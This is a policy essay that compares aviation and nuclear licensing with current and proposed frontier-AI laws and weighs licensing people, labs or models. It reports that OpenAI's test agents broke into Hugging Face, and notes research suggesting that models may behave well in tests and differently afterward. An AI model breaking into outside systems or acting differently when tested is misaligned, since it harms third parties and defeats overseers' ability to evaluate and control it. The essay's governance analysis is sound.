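By 1970, the United States already licensed aircraft, airlines, pilots and mechanics, so having these licenses cannot explain why American flying became so much safer afterward. The standards behind the licenses changed a great deal, which may explain part of the improvement. Other countries also built up their own regulators during the same period. But several other causes could have been as important.

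Regions that complete more of their accident investigations do not always have lower accident rates, which suggests that investigation does not matter more than everything else. IATA found that only 63 percent of investigations of accidents from 2019 to 2023 had produced the reports that the Chicago Convention requires. Africa had the lowest completion rate, at 19 percent, and the highest accident rate. But the Commonwealth of Independent States had the highest completion rate, at 81 percent, and more than 12 times the accident rate of North Asia, which completed 67 percent of its investigations.

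Investigations may still be useful. A Chinese airline can learn from an American report, so the benefit isn't limited to the region that investigated. Investigations and licenses also depend on each other. Airlines didn't have to install the smoke detectors the NTSB wanted in cargo holds until the FAA required them.

Sharing information about near misses can prevent accidents without a new rule. In the late 1990s, the FAA and the American aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study accident data and agree on improvements, most of which companies adopted voluntarily. The team reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. It was assessing its own work without a comparison group, and the risk was also falling in other countries. Still, the decline was fast enough that voluntary cooperation plausibly contributed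 to it.

Nuclear companies share reports through INPO for a similar reason. The manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor could have passed its engineer's warning to the plant's operators without a new license.

Economic incentives also encourage safety. An accident can raise an airline's insurance costs and drive away passengers. Rose's accident data showed no increase in risk after the United States ended federal control of fares and routes in 1978, though she describes fears at the time that price competition would make airlines less safe. An unplanned shutdown can cost a nuclear plant's owner a day's revenue or more, so the owner has a reason to avoid one even without inspections.

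Technology probably explains a large share of the improvement in aviation safety. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes much of it to new technology in each generation of aircraft. More reliable jet engines alone removed a common source of emergencies. Regulators rarely invent new technology, but they still have to check that it is safe, as the 737 MAX showed.

Airports affect how bad an accident becomes. IATA says airport facilities contributed to 16 percent of accidents in 2025, and that rigid structures near runways probably turned some survivable accidents into fatal ones. American airports have operating certificates, but these are separate from the certificates for the airplane, the airline and the crew. A study that compares only those three layers could wrongly credit or blame one of them for the condition of a runway.

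### What can be ranked in aviation

The evidence supports some safety measures within a layer more strongly than others. Terrain warnings, collision warnings and envelope protection have the strongest support among changes to the airplane, because each targets a kind of accident that became rarer. Small airlines in financial trouble are a better target for inspectors than large profitable ones, although Madsen's results complicate that advice. For pilots, the evidence favors the content of training over a fixed number of flight hours.

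The available evidence can't rank the aircraft's certificates, the airline's certificate and the pilot's certificate by how much each contributes to safety. The statistics are best for the aircraft, partly because it is the easiest to study. Researchers can check whether and when a warning system was installed, but judgment is harder to measure. The Colgan crash is strong evidence that a pilot's competence can decide whether people live, but it doesn't show how many more crashes there would be if airlines alone decided who could fly.

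Drones may eventually provide a more direct test. If the FAA's final Part 108 rule drops the pilot certificate, the regulator will, unusually, have removed a personal license from part of an industry while keeping it elsewhere. Researchers could then compare accidents under that rule with those under the existing one. They would have to allow for larger drones, longer flights and more automation under the new rule, and the results might not apply to airliners.

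### What can be ranked in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers already use a measure very close to safety load, called risk achievement worth, for individual parts of a plant instead of licenses. It is the estimated core-damage frequency with a component out of action, divided by the normal estimate. If the normal estimate is one in 100,000 per year and would rise to five in 100,000 without a certain pump, the pump's risk achievement worth is 5. Engineers can make the same calculation for a step that operators must take in an accident.

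A plant's owner can therefore rank its pumps, valves and emergency actions, as long as the risk model is sound. The ranking may differ greatly between plants. At an older reactor, an operator may need to start cooling by hand, while a newer design may cool itself.

The same calculation can't easily cover the company. A risk model may include the chance that a pump fails and the chance that an operator forgets to start it, but it normally has no entry for a manager who raises many such probabilities at once by postponing maintenance on every pump and cutting the operators' training. The studies of reactor sales and safety culture try to measure the company's influence from outside, but they find modest or uncertain effects on minor events, and nobody knows how well minor events predict a meltdown.

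The evidence can't show whether the plant's operating license or the operators' individual licenses prevent more accidents. It also can't separate the effect of approving the plant from the effect of approving the company that runs it, because the operating license covers both. An engineer could estimate what would happen if an operator failed to act, but not how often operators would fail to act if the NRC stopped licensing them.

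## What AI laws and bills attach their duties to

An AI model is a program that a company trains by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program can do useful things with text, images or code. The European Union and several US states have laws on the most capable models, known as frontier models, but none of these laws requires a company to get government permission before training or releasing one. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of December 2, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

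The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a more sweeping proposal to license AI companies much as the government licenses national banks.

### Triggers and duties

A trigger is the property that brings someone under a rule, and a duty is what they must then do. For an airline, carrying passengers for pay is a trigger, and holding an operating certificate is a duty. A rule's trigger and its duties can apply to different things, such as a product and an organization. The trigger in California's main AI law is the amount of computing used to train a model, which is a fact about the product, but most of the law's duties fall on the company.

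Duties to publish, register or hire an auditor are not licenses, because they give the state no permission to refuse or withdraw.

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Trigger | Layer the duties reach | Does a developer need a license? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Offering such a model in the EU; more duties presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Product and company | No, but regulators can restrict or recall a model |
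| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ operations; some duties also require revenue over $500 million | Company, with reports on each product | No; disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to California's | Company | No; disclosure and registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; annual audits from 2028 | Frontier developers | Company | No; disclosure and audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026; under revision | Over 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and spending | Company, with reports and emergency orders on products | No, but outside verifiers do |
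| National AI Charter Act | Framework, not yet a bill | Being an "AI company", which the framework doesn't define | Company and high-risk products | Yes |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | The company's own signature | Company | No; voluntary |

### Laws already passed

Since August 2025, the EU has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Every provider must document its model. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations), the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Commission uses a separate test to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. This resembles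 the FAA's power to ground a type of aircraft, except that the Commission does not approve models beforehand.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The company must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model of this size, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek a fine if the company breaks its promises, but doesn't judge beforehand whether they are good enough.

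New York's RAISE Act uses similar thresholds and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement with a new state office. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which should make it harder for a company to publish one procedure and follow another. California has also enacted SB 813, which grew out of a proposal to let the state designate private organizations that developers could hire to verify their safety work. Under that proposal, the state would approve the verifier rather than the developer.

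### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tier below. The money thresholds count amounts from the previous 36 months, including those of a company's affiliates.

| Tier | Trigger | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
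| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | A published safety framework; an annual audit; registration; regular reports, normally quarterly, on risks from using its models internally |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

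Obligations in the bill's text depend on computing and money, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that they would depend on what a system can do. A model's capabilities matter only afterward, when the developer assesses its risks or the government considers an emergency order.

Computing and spending are easier to verify than capability, but they are imperfect substitutes for it. A company has to meet both financial tests to move up a tier. One that spent $20 billion on AI development but earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, where it would not need an audit or a published framework. Its models could still be as dangerous as any other company's. This could happen with research laboratories that postpone selling anything.

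A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking better algorithms and cheaper hardware into account, and could raise them but not lower them. If a better training method let companies build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The computing total includes later training as well as the original run, so a developer could not stay under the limit by splitting the training into stages.

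### When a modified model needs a new report

A frontier developer would have to publish a new report before or when it releases a model with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how the model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are letting customers train the model further, releasing the model's weights and adding a new feature.

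Considering deployment is sensible because the same weights can become more dangerous in a new setting. For example, a new feature might let a model that could only answer questions run programs on other people's computers. But the definition is nearly circular, since a change requires an assessment if it is the kind of change that requires one. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

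Large developers would describe in their frameworks how they decide which changes qualify. This would give them a reason to find that a change is small, as section 50.59 does for nuclear plant owners. The consequences of a larger change would be milder for AI developers, who would only have to publish a report and could release the model the same day, while a plant owner whose change is too large must wait for the NRC's permission.

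### Registration that looks like a license

One clause of the FRONTIER Act reads much like a licensing law. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it had a current disclosure statement and had paid a fee. The statement would list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company would renew it every year.

The Under Secretary could not reject an accurate statement on the grounds that the company was unsafe, or cancel one after an accident. The clause therefore creates a register, like the one that records who owns an aircraft. A register is still useful, since a regulator needs to know which companies exist before it can inspect them. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, while breaking most of the other reporting and audit rules could cost up to $1 million a day for each violation.

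### The verifiers who would need a license

The bill's only true licenses would go to independent verification organizations, the outside bodies that assess very large developers. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, explain its methods and describe its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary could refuse the license and would have to revoke it in some cases, such as when the verifier seriously departed from its plan.

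The assessment would go further than the annual audit, which mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate, including for models the company uses only internally. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily weigh the same model differently. Aircraft designers may not weigh the convenience of air travel against the chance of a crash in this way.

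The process would run as follows:

1. The verifier gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, it sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will carry out any recommended corrections.
4. Within another seven days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate.
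5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk at any point, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The simultaneous reports resemble those of Millstone's consultants, but Millstone could not restart until the NRC was satisfied. The FRONTIER Act requires the developer to respond to the recommendations but does not require it to adopt them, although later regulations might.

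The developer would also choose and pay its verifier. To discourage leniency, the bill would take away a verifier's license if models it assessed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem, recommended a sufficient remedy and been ignored. This gives the verifier a strong reason to document problems. Other provisions weaken the pressure on verifiers, because people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

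The scheme also depends on someone qualifying as a verifier, because very large developers would not have to comply until at least a year after the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier able to take on a client. If the independence rules excluded most people with the necessary expertise, the strictest duty in the bill might never take effect.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This roughly means a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

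A provisional order could last up to 45 days and would need only a preliminary determination. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require a full written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. Orders would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade an order by renaming a slightly altered copy. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

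This power over the product is considerable and would reach even the smallest frontier developers. The provisional stage could also help with the kind of problem that arose at Davis-Besse, where the NRC hesitated because it thought it needed direct proof of a leak.

But a regulator that can withhold a license has an advantage the Secretary would lack. At Millstone the company had the burden of proof, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the government to show every 90 days that the danger remained. The Secretary could reduce this disadvantage by making specific safeguards conditions for lifting the order, which would create a checklist much like the ones the NRC used.

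The power also doesn't cover a company that is badly run but has no model known to be dangerous. The FAA could ground ValuJet because of how it managed its maintenance. If an AI developer neglected its safety framework for years, the government could seek fines and ask a court to enforce the framework, but it could not suspend the company's work without tying an imminent catastrophe to a particular model.

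### Whether states could license developers

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act did not create a license and would have prevented states from creating one. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The auditing category included any requirement concerning catastrophic risk that a developer obtain certification, registration or "other approval" as a condition of training or releasing a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

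Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. On November 19, she released a summary of a new version that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That might let a state license developers after all. But it isn't always easy to judge whether a state law is more protective. A state that licensed individual engineers but required no audits would be stricter than the federal rule in one layer and weaker in another. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide.

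The bill's prospects are unclear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. H.R. 9925 will expire with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

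Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also written a draft bill. Earlier, in July 2025, it proposed a disclosure standard that would have required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, but not to get permission to train or release a model.

### The charter framework

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which she released as a framework on October 1, would require licenses for both AI companies and high-risk systems. A company would need a public charter, with reapproval every ten years. A high-risk system would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release. Of the American proposals, this is the closest to aviation, where the airline and the aircraft each need a certificate.

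According to Broadband Breakfast, a new federal agency would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, while larger ones would need the approval of Congress, an unusual licensing authority. The NRC and the FAA judge applications against written standards, and applicants can challenge the result. Members of Congress could refuse a charter because they disliked the company's politics, or grant one because it employed many of their constituents. The $1 billion trigger is also flawed because a startup's valuation can pass it when the company raises money, without any change in its models or how it manages them.

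The charter's conditions go well beyond safety. A chartered company could not own both AI systems and the computing infrastructure they run on, and it would have to bargain with unions. Other conditions resemble those in aviation and nuclear licensing, such as an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board and a shutdown mechanism that federal inspectors could trigger. The conditions that go beyond safety give more companies a reason to oppose the charter, though supporters may see them as its purpose.

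### People and signatures

None of these laws and proposals would examine the individuals who develop AI models. The nearest equivalent is the FRONTIER Act's review of verifiers' technical qualifications, which would apply to the people checking the developers' work.

The FRONTIER Act wouldn't require a developer's executives to sign anything about safety either. The lead auditor would sign the annual audit, and a senior person at the verification organization would certify each assessment. The developer would have to name people for the government to contact, but these contacts would not have to vouch for the company's safety. In the annual audit, the auditor would at least check whether the company had put senior staff in charge of its framework and given them enough authority.

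Jayapal's framework would require executives to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. This is stricter than the FAA's requirement that an airline name an accountable executive. Having to sign gives executives a reason to question their engineers first, though it won't make them better at judging a model.

Employees may know about problems that executives and auditors don't. SB 53 protects certain workers who report catastrophic risks. The draft that became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) also had whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the bill has none. It would let anyone report a safety incident to the government confidentially, but if a manager guesses which employee made the report, confidentiality helps that employee less than whistleblower protections would.

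### Government influence without a license

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. AP reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These commitments apply to the company, not its individual models. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, and a developer that didn't sign has no duties under it.

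Policymakers in Washington have also considered a watchdog that the AI industry would fund. Industry-funded bodies differ in what they oversee and how much power they have. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations grades companies but leaves licensing to the NRC. FINRA is funded by American brokerage firms and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most firms that deal with the public must join it by law, and their brokers must pass its examinations. An AI watchdog on that model could examine individual developers without a government agency having to write or grade the tests.

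The government can also restrict a model under laws that have little to do with whether it is safe. Export controls, for example, limit who may receive a technology, usually by requiring a license for each kind of transfer. In June 2026, they led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, so the government strongly affected the product layer without a scheme for approving models. Such controls can take effect quickly, but a model that passes them may still be dangerous to the people allowed to use it.

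The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a developer's work because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other action taken substantially for that reason. Developers would therefore have the protection of written findings, deadlines and hearings. The act would not stop officials from using export controls for a different purpose, such as keeping a technology away from a rival's military, even if the result was the same.

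## Choosing between licensing AI people, labs and models

An airplane, its pilot and the airline that flies it are easy to tell apart, so a regulator can license each separately. AI has no such clear division, because one company, often called a lab, may design, train, run and sell access to a model, and its customers may then change the model.

| Existing license | Nearest AI equivalent | Where the match breaks |
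|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Approval of a trained model | Labs update models far more often than manufacturers change aircraft designs |
| Production certificate | Approval of how a lab copies and stores the weights | Every copy is exact, so factory errors hardly matter, but anyone who obtains the weights can make more |
| Airworthiness certificate | Approval of one deployment, meaning a model with its tools, permissions and safeguards | One model can have thousands of deployments, many of them set up by customers |
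| Air carrier certificate or reactor operating license | License for the lab | The lab is manufacturer and operator at once |
| Repair station certificate | License for a company that modifies someone else's model | Maintenance restores an approved condition, while modification can add new abilities |
| Pilot or reactor operator license | License for a user, an engineer or a person able to stop a training run | Nobody clearly has the pilot's job |

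Combining the manufacturer and the operator removes a check. An airline can refuse an airplane from Boeing and has to report defects in the ones it accepts. When a lab runs its own model, the employees who find a fault work for the executives who want to sell the model. The lab can at least correct a fault quickly, because it runs every copy itself, whereas Airbus had to wait for airlines to reload the software on thousands of A320s. The lab loses this advantage if it releases the weights, since it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

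Copying also means that a model can be dangerous before its release. An unsafe aircraft design harms nobody until someone builds and flies the aircraft, but a model is ready to use as soon as training ends. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) draw a similar contrast with medicine in *An FDA for AI?*. A drug that fails its trials usually sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will take it for another purpose, while a thief could copy and run a model that its developer had decided not to release.

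### Looking for the pilot

Licensing everyone who drafts letters with a chatbot would cost a great deal, because a popular model has millions of users, and it would prevent few accidents. Users are the closest match to pilots because they give the model its instructions, but they see only its output and can't tell whether training left it with a hidden fault. A license might make sense for a few jobs, such as directing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that help run an electricity network.

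The engineers who train a model have more influence over its behavior, but they are more like aircraft designers, most of whom need no personal license. The person who can stop a training run or a test is probably the closest match to a licensed role, since that job resembles a senior reactor operator's.

A personal license works when examiners know which skills matter and the license holder has time to use them. AI doesn't meet the first condition well. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) described the science of evaluating AI as "very much in its infancy". Researchers have learned more since then, but an examination written now could still leave out the accident that eventually happens, as the NRC's examination did before Three Mile Island.

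Whether a supervisor has time to act depends on the danger. A training run can last for months, so a supervisor who notices something odd may have days to decide what to do. Agents can act much faster. If 1,000 agents each take one action a second, they take 3.6 million actions in an hour, far too many for one person to follow.

For now, a lab could name the people who may stop a run, drill them and protect them from commercial pressure, and a regulator could inspect the drills. Part 53 treats generally licensed reactor operators in much the same way, but they work at plants whose designs limit accidents without human help. Nobody has shown that a frontier model's design does this.

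The government could also ban people from the AI industry without licensing them. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill that would require labs to get federal permission to work on advanced AI, includes ten-year industry bans for employees. Like the NRC's bans after Davis-Besse, these would be better suited to punishing proven lies than honest mistakes.

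### The case for regulating the company

Licensing companies works when the regulator can find them and credibly threaten to stop them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten, which is few enough to inspect. The threat is harder to judge. Anthropic's temporary shutdown of two models under export controls shows that the government can interrupt a service, but this will become harder as hospitals and banks come to depend on these models. An AI regulator could, however, stop a lab from training or testing new models while customers went on using the old ones, an option the NRC lacked at Millstone.

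Ball and Ramakrishnan want the rules to cover large developers, whatever models they make. Their sample law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They leave open whether these companies should need a license or only have to disclose information. Their argument rests on six premises, some stronger than others.

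**Training computation is a poor measure of danger.** In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which got better results partly by using more computation when it answered a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at math and coding, but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in a California bill vetoed that month. A threshold based on a lab spending $1 billion may have a similar weakness. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that many more companies could produce frontier models if progress depends less on enormous training runs. Some of them might spend far less than $1 billion.

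**Training computation is also hard to define.** Regulators would have to decide whether to count failed runs, the computation used to generate artificial training data, and, if a model keeps learning after release, all its later use. Toner and Fist, summarizing a series of expert workshops, add that companies would look for ways to stay under a computation limit, as people split up bank transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold.

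But companies can manipulate spending figures too. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. That answers the worry about shell companies better than the one about accounting, because a large technology company could still argue about how much of a shared data center's cost belongs to advanced AI.

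**A trigger based on dangerous abilities would discourage companies from looking for them**, because finding one would bring the company under strict rules. This is a good argument against using abilities as the only trigger, but a weaker one against testing models, since a regulator can require every company above a spending threshold to run the same tests.

**Many dangers come from how a lab operates or combines models, not from a single model.** A lab might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. It might also combine a capable agent with a weaker model that can supply knowledge about biological weapons, and reviewers who looked at either model alone could miss the risk. This premise is the strongest, and it fits Davis-Besse, where nobody connected the scattered warning signs.

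**Companies change more slowly than their products.** Ball and Ramakrishnan liken AI to banking, where regulators mostly oversee the institution, rather than to medicine, where they approve each drug. A pill doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a bank can quickly make a safe product dangerous. The comparison supports continuous oversight of labs, but it doesn't show that regulators should skip product approval, since aviation has both.

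**Regulators have too little expertise to watch everyone.** A high spending threshold lets them focus on the largest labs and spares startups, but it also exempts a small company with a cheap and dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that if such models spread widely, "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest strengthening essential services against attack, partly with frontier models, and argue that the leading labs would still need oversight.

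A company-based rule can also leave a particular release unchecked. Under one version that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, a lab would report regularly on new abilities it had found and disclose any major decision likely to increase them. But disclosure doesn't give the regulator power to block a release. A well-run lab can still misjudge one model, and if it publishes the weights, suspending its license afterward won't undo the release.

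Some proposals combine the two approaches. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover a developer only if it trains very large models and either takes in more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft based on that framework, under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model that posed a near-term catastrophic risk. In September, Senate negotiators were considering combining a duty of care for AI companies with a government power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

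### The case for approving models

Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, a company must carry out tests, and the regulator uses the evidence to decide whether the company may continue. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, propose such a decision at up to three points: before a developer trains a model, before it releases the weights, and before it offers access through an API, which lets customers' software use the model on the developer's computers.

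They borrow something different from each regulator:

- **Aviation** offers a certificate for the design, followed by permission to make copies.
- **Medicine** offers a series of stages, from early research to monitoring after sale, so that the regulator is involved well before the final decision.
- **Nuclear power** offers separate permission to build and to operate, along with built-in protection against accidents. For AI, that could mean keeping a model's computers disconnected from outside networks and preventing its weights from leaving.

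Before starting development, a developer would have to argue that its model will be safe to release. The developer would therefore bear the burden of proof, which it does not under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

Approval can also change how companies behave between decisions. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn the most from their newest products and always have more awaiting review. A company therefore wants the regulator to trust it, and tests its drugs more thoroughly than it otherwise would. AI labs also depend on their next model, so approval could give them the same incentive.

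However, approving a product works well only if the design stays stable and tests predict how it will behave in use. AI falls short on both. Customers can alter a model's risks by training it further or connecting it to new software. Testers can also look only for dangers they have imagined. The stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also cite research suggesting that training may lead advanced models to behave well in tests and differently afterward, a problem that doesn't arise with airplanes.

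Tests are still useful despite these problems. If a model helps a tester plan a biological attack, that is strong evidence of danger, but if it doesn't, the tester may have asked the wrong way. A regulator can therefore rely on tests more when it refuses a model than when it approves one, and it should be careful about letting a certificate imply that a model is safe.

Another difficulty is that the NRC's 18-month limit for new reactors would be too long for AI. OpenAI's o3-mini matched o1 at math and coding only a few months after o1 came out. Mark and Scher support approval but acknowledge that ordinary American rulemaking may be too slow. They also expect lawsuits. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, so a law restricting the release of weights has a better chance in court than one restricting the publication of research.

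A narrower scheme would require approval only for steps that a lab can't undo, especially the first release of a powerful model's weights. If approval delays a release by three months, the developer loses some sales and users miss some benefits, but a mistaken release is permanent. Ordinary updates to a model that stays on the lab's own computers are easier to reverse and could go through a faster process.

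### Model updates as change control

A lab may alter a model's weights, its instructions, its safeguards or the tools it can use many times a year. If each alteration needed approval, reviewers would spend most of their time on trivial ones. If none did, the approved model could soon bear little resemblance to the one in use. Nuclear plants face the same problem, and section 50.59 lets them make small changes after answering a set of questions. A version for AI might ask whether a change would:

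1. noticeably improve the model at tasks on a list of dangerous abilities;
2. weaken a safeguard on which the approval relied;
3. let the model act in a new way, for example by running programs on outside computers or working with many copies of itself;
4. give access to a new group of people, or make the weights easier to steal; or
5. make the tests behind the approval less reliable.

A lab that answered no to every question could proceed and keep a record. If it answered yes to any of them, it would need to get permission, or at least give advance notice. The fifth question addresses the kind of failure that occurred at San Onofre, where the company's answers depended on an incorrect model of steam flow. This question would cover an update that made an AI model better at recognizing when someone was testing it.

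Deciding whether a change needs approval would be harder for an AI lab than for a nuclear plant. An engineer can often calculate what a new pump will do before installing it, but a lab may learn what further training has done to a model only by testing the result. The lab would therefore have to run the tests before it could decide whether the change needed approval.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a lab may make any update that raises a dangerous-skills score by no more than 5 percent. Twelve monthly updates that each raised the score by 4 percent would all pass, but together they would raise it by about 60 percent. If the lab instead had to compare every update with the last version the regulator reviewed, the second update would exceed the limit.

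ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants much stricter controls, proposes a simpler screen in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need a license for each application built on a licensed model, but approval would be automatic if the application was substantially similar to one already licensed and brought no significant increase in capability. This would save reviewers time, although people would argue over what counts as "significant," as they do over "minimal" in nuclear power.

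Ball and Ramakrishnan would have labs report at fixed intervals on everything they train, store or offer, and report major decisions in between. This avoids having to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. It works well for disclosure, but a regulator that approves models would still need to say which version it had approved.

The EU needs a cutoff for a different reason, to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as its provider. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is one-third of the relevant legal threshold.

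This rule is easy to apply and exempts thousands of businesses that make small adjustments. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Someone can strip out a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original computation and stay far below the threshold. A rule based on what the modification did would catch this more often, but many companies that modify models couldn't assess the effects of their changes. Carpenter and Ezell note that these companies often lack the original developer's expertise, money and inside information.

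### Four test cases

The first case happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported the next month that about 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI's report, the company realized on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

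The other three are hypothetical. In the first, thieves copy the weights of a powerful model from a licensed lab. In the second, a large developer publishes the weights of a model that later proves useful for making biological weapons. In the third, a company that has spent only $30 million trains a dangerous model with less computation than any law's threshold.

Two of the options in the table don't fit neatly into the three layers. Smith and ControlAI would license the large data centers where labs train models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would have developers register frontier models and tell the government confidentially what they know about the risks. No official would review a model before it was registered, but businesses could not lawfully buy an unregistered model, so suspending a registration would work as an "off-switch". The power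 to suspend registration makes her register closer to a license than the FRONTIER Act's register is.

| Option | Break-in at Hugging Face | Stolen weights | Open-weight release | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License the people who can stop a run | Could help if they noticed in time | Little effect | One of them might refuse to approve it | Works only if small developers must employ one |
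| License large labs | Covers how the lab runs its tests | Can require security beforehand | No veto unless the license includes one | Misses it |
| Approve models before release | Misses it, because the danger arose in testing | Too late if thieves strike first | Can stop it | Works only if the trigger covers the model |
| Approve training and release | Can set conditions for tests | Can require security before training | Can stop it | Same weakness |
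| License data centers | Helps only if the host must watch tests | Hosts might refuse to run a recognizable copy | Hosts might refuse known dangerous uses | Misses small training runs |
| Register models, with power to suspend | Gives the regulator information but no control over tests | Deters lawful buyers, not thieves | Deters lawful buyers after suspension | Works only if the model must be registered |

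The break-in is the clearest argument for licensing the lab. The damage happened during a test, so a review of the finished model before its sale would have been too late. An inspector could have asked beforehand how OpenAI kept its agents away from outside systems and who would notice if they got out. A license would give the inspector the right to an answer, although the inspections of ValuJet showed that it doesn't guarantee anyone will ask.

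Smith uses theft to show why approval at release isn't enough. A rival could steal a model from a poorly protected data center during training, so security rules would have to apply from the start of training. Either a company license or a training license could include them. Once the weights have been stolen, a license gives the regulator power only over the company that lost them, not over the thief.

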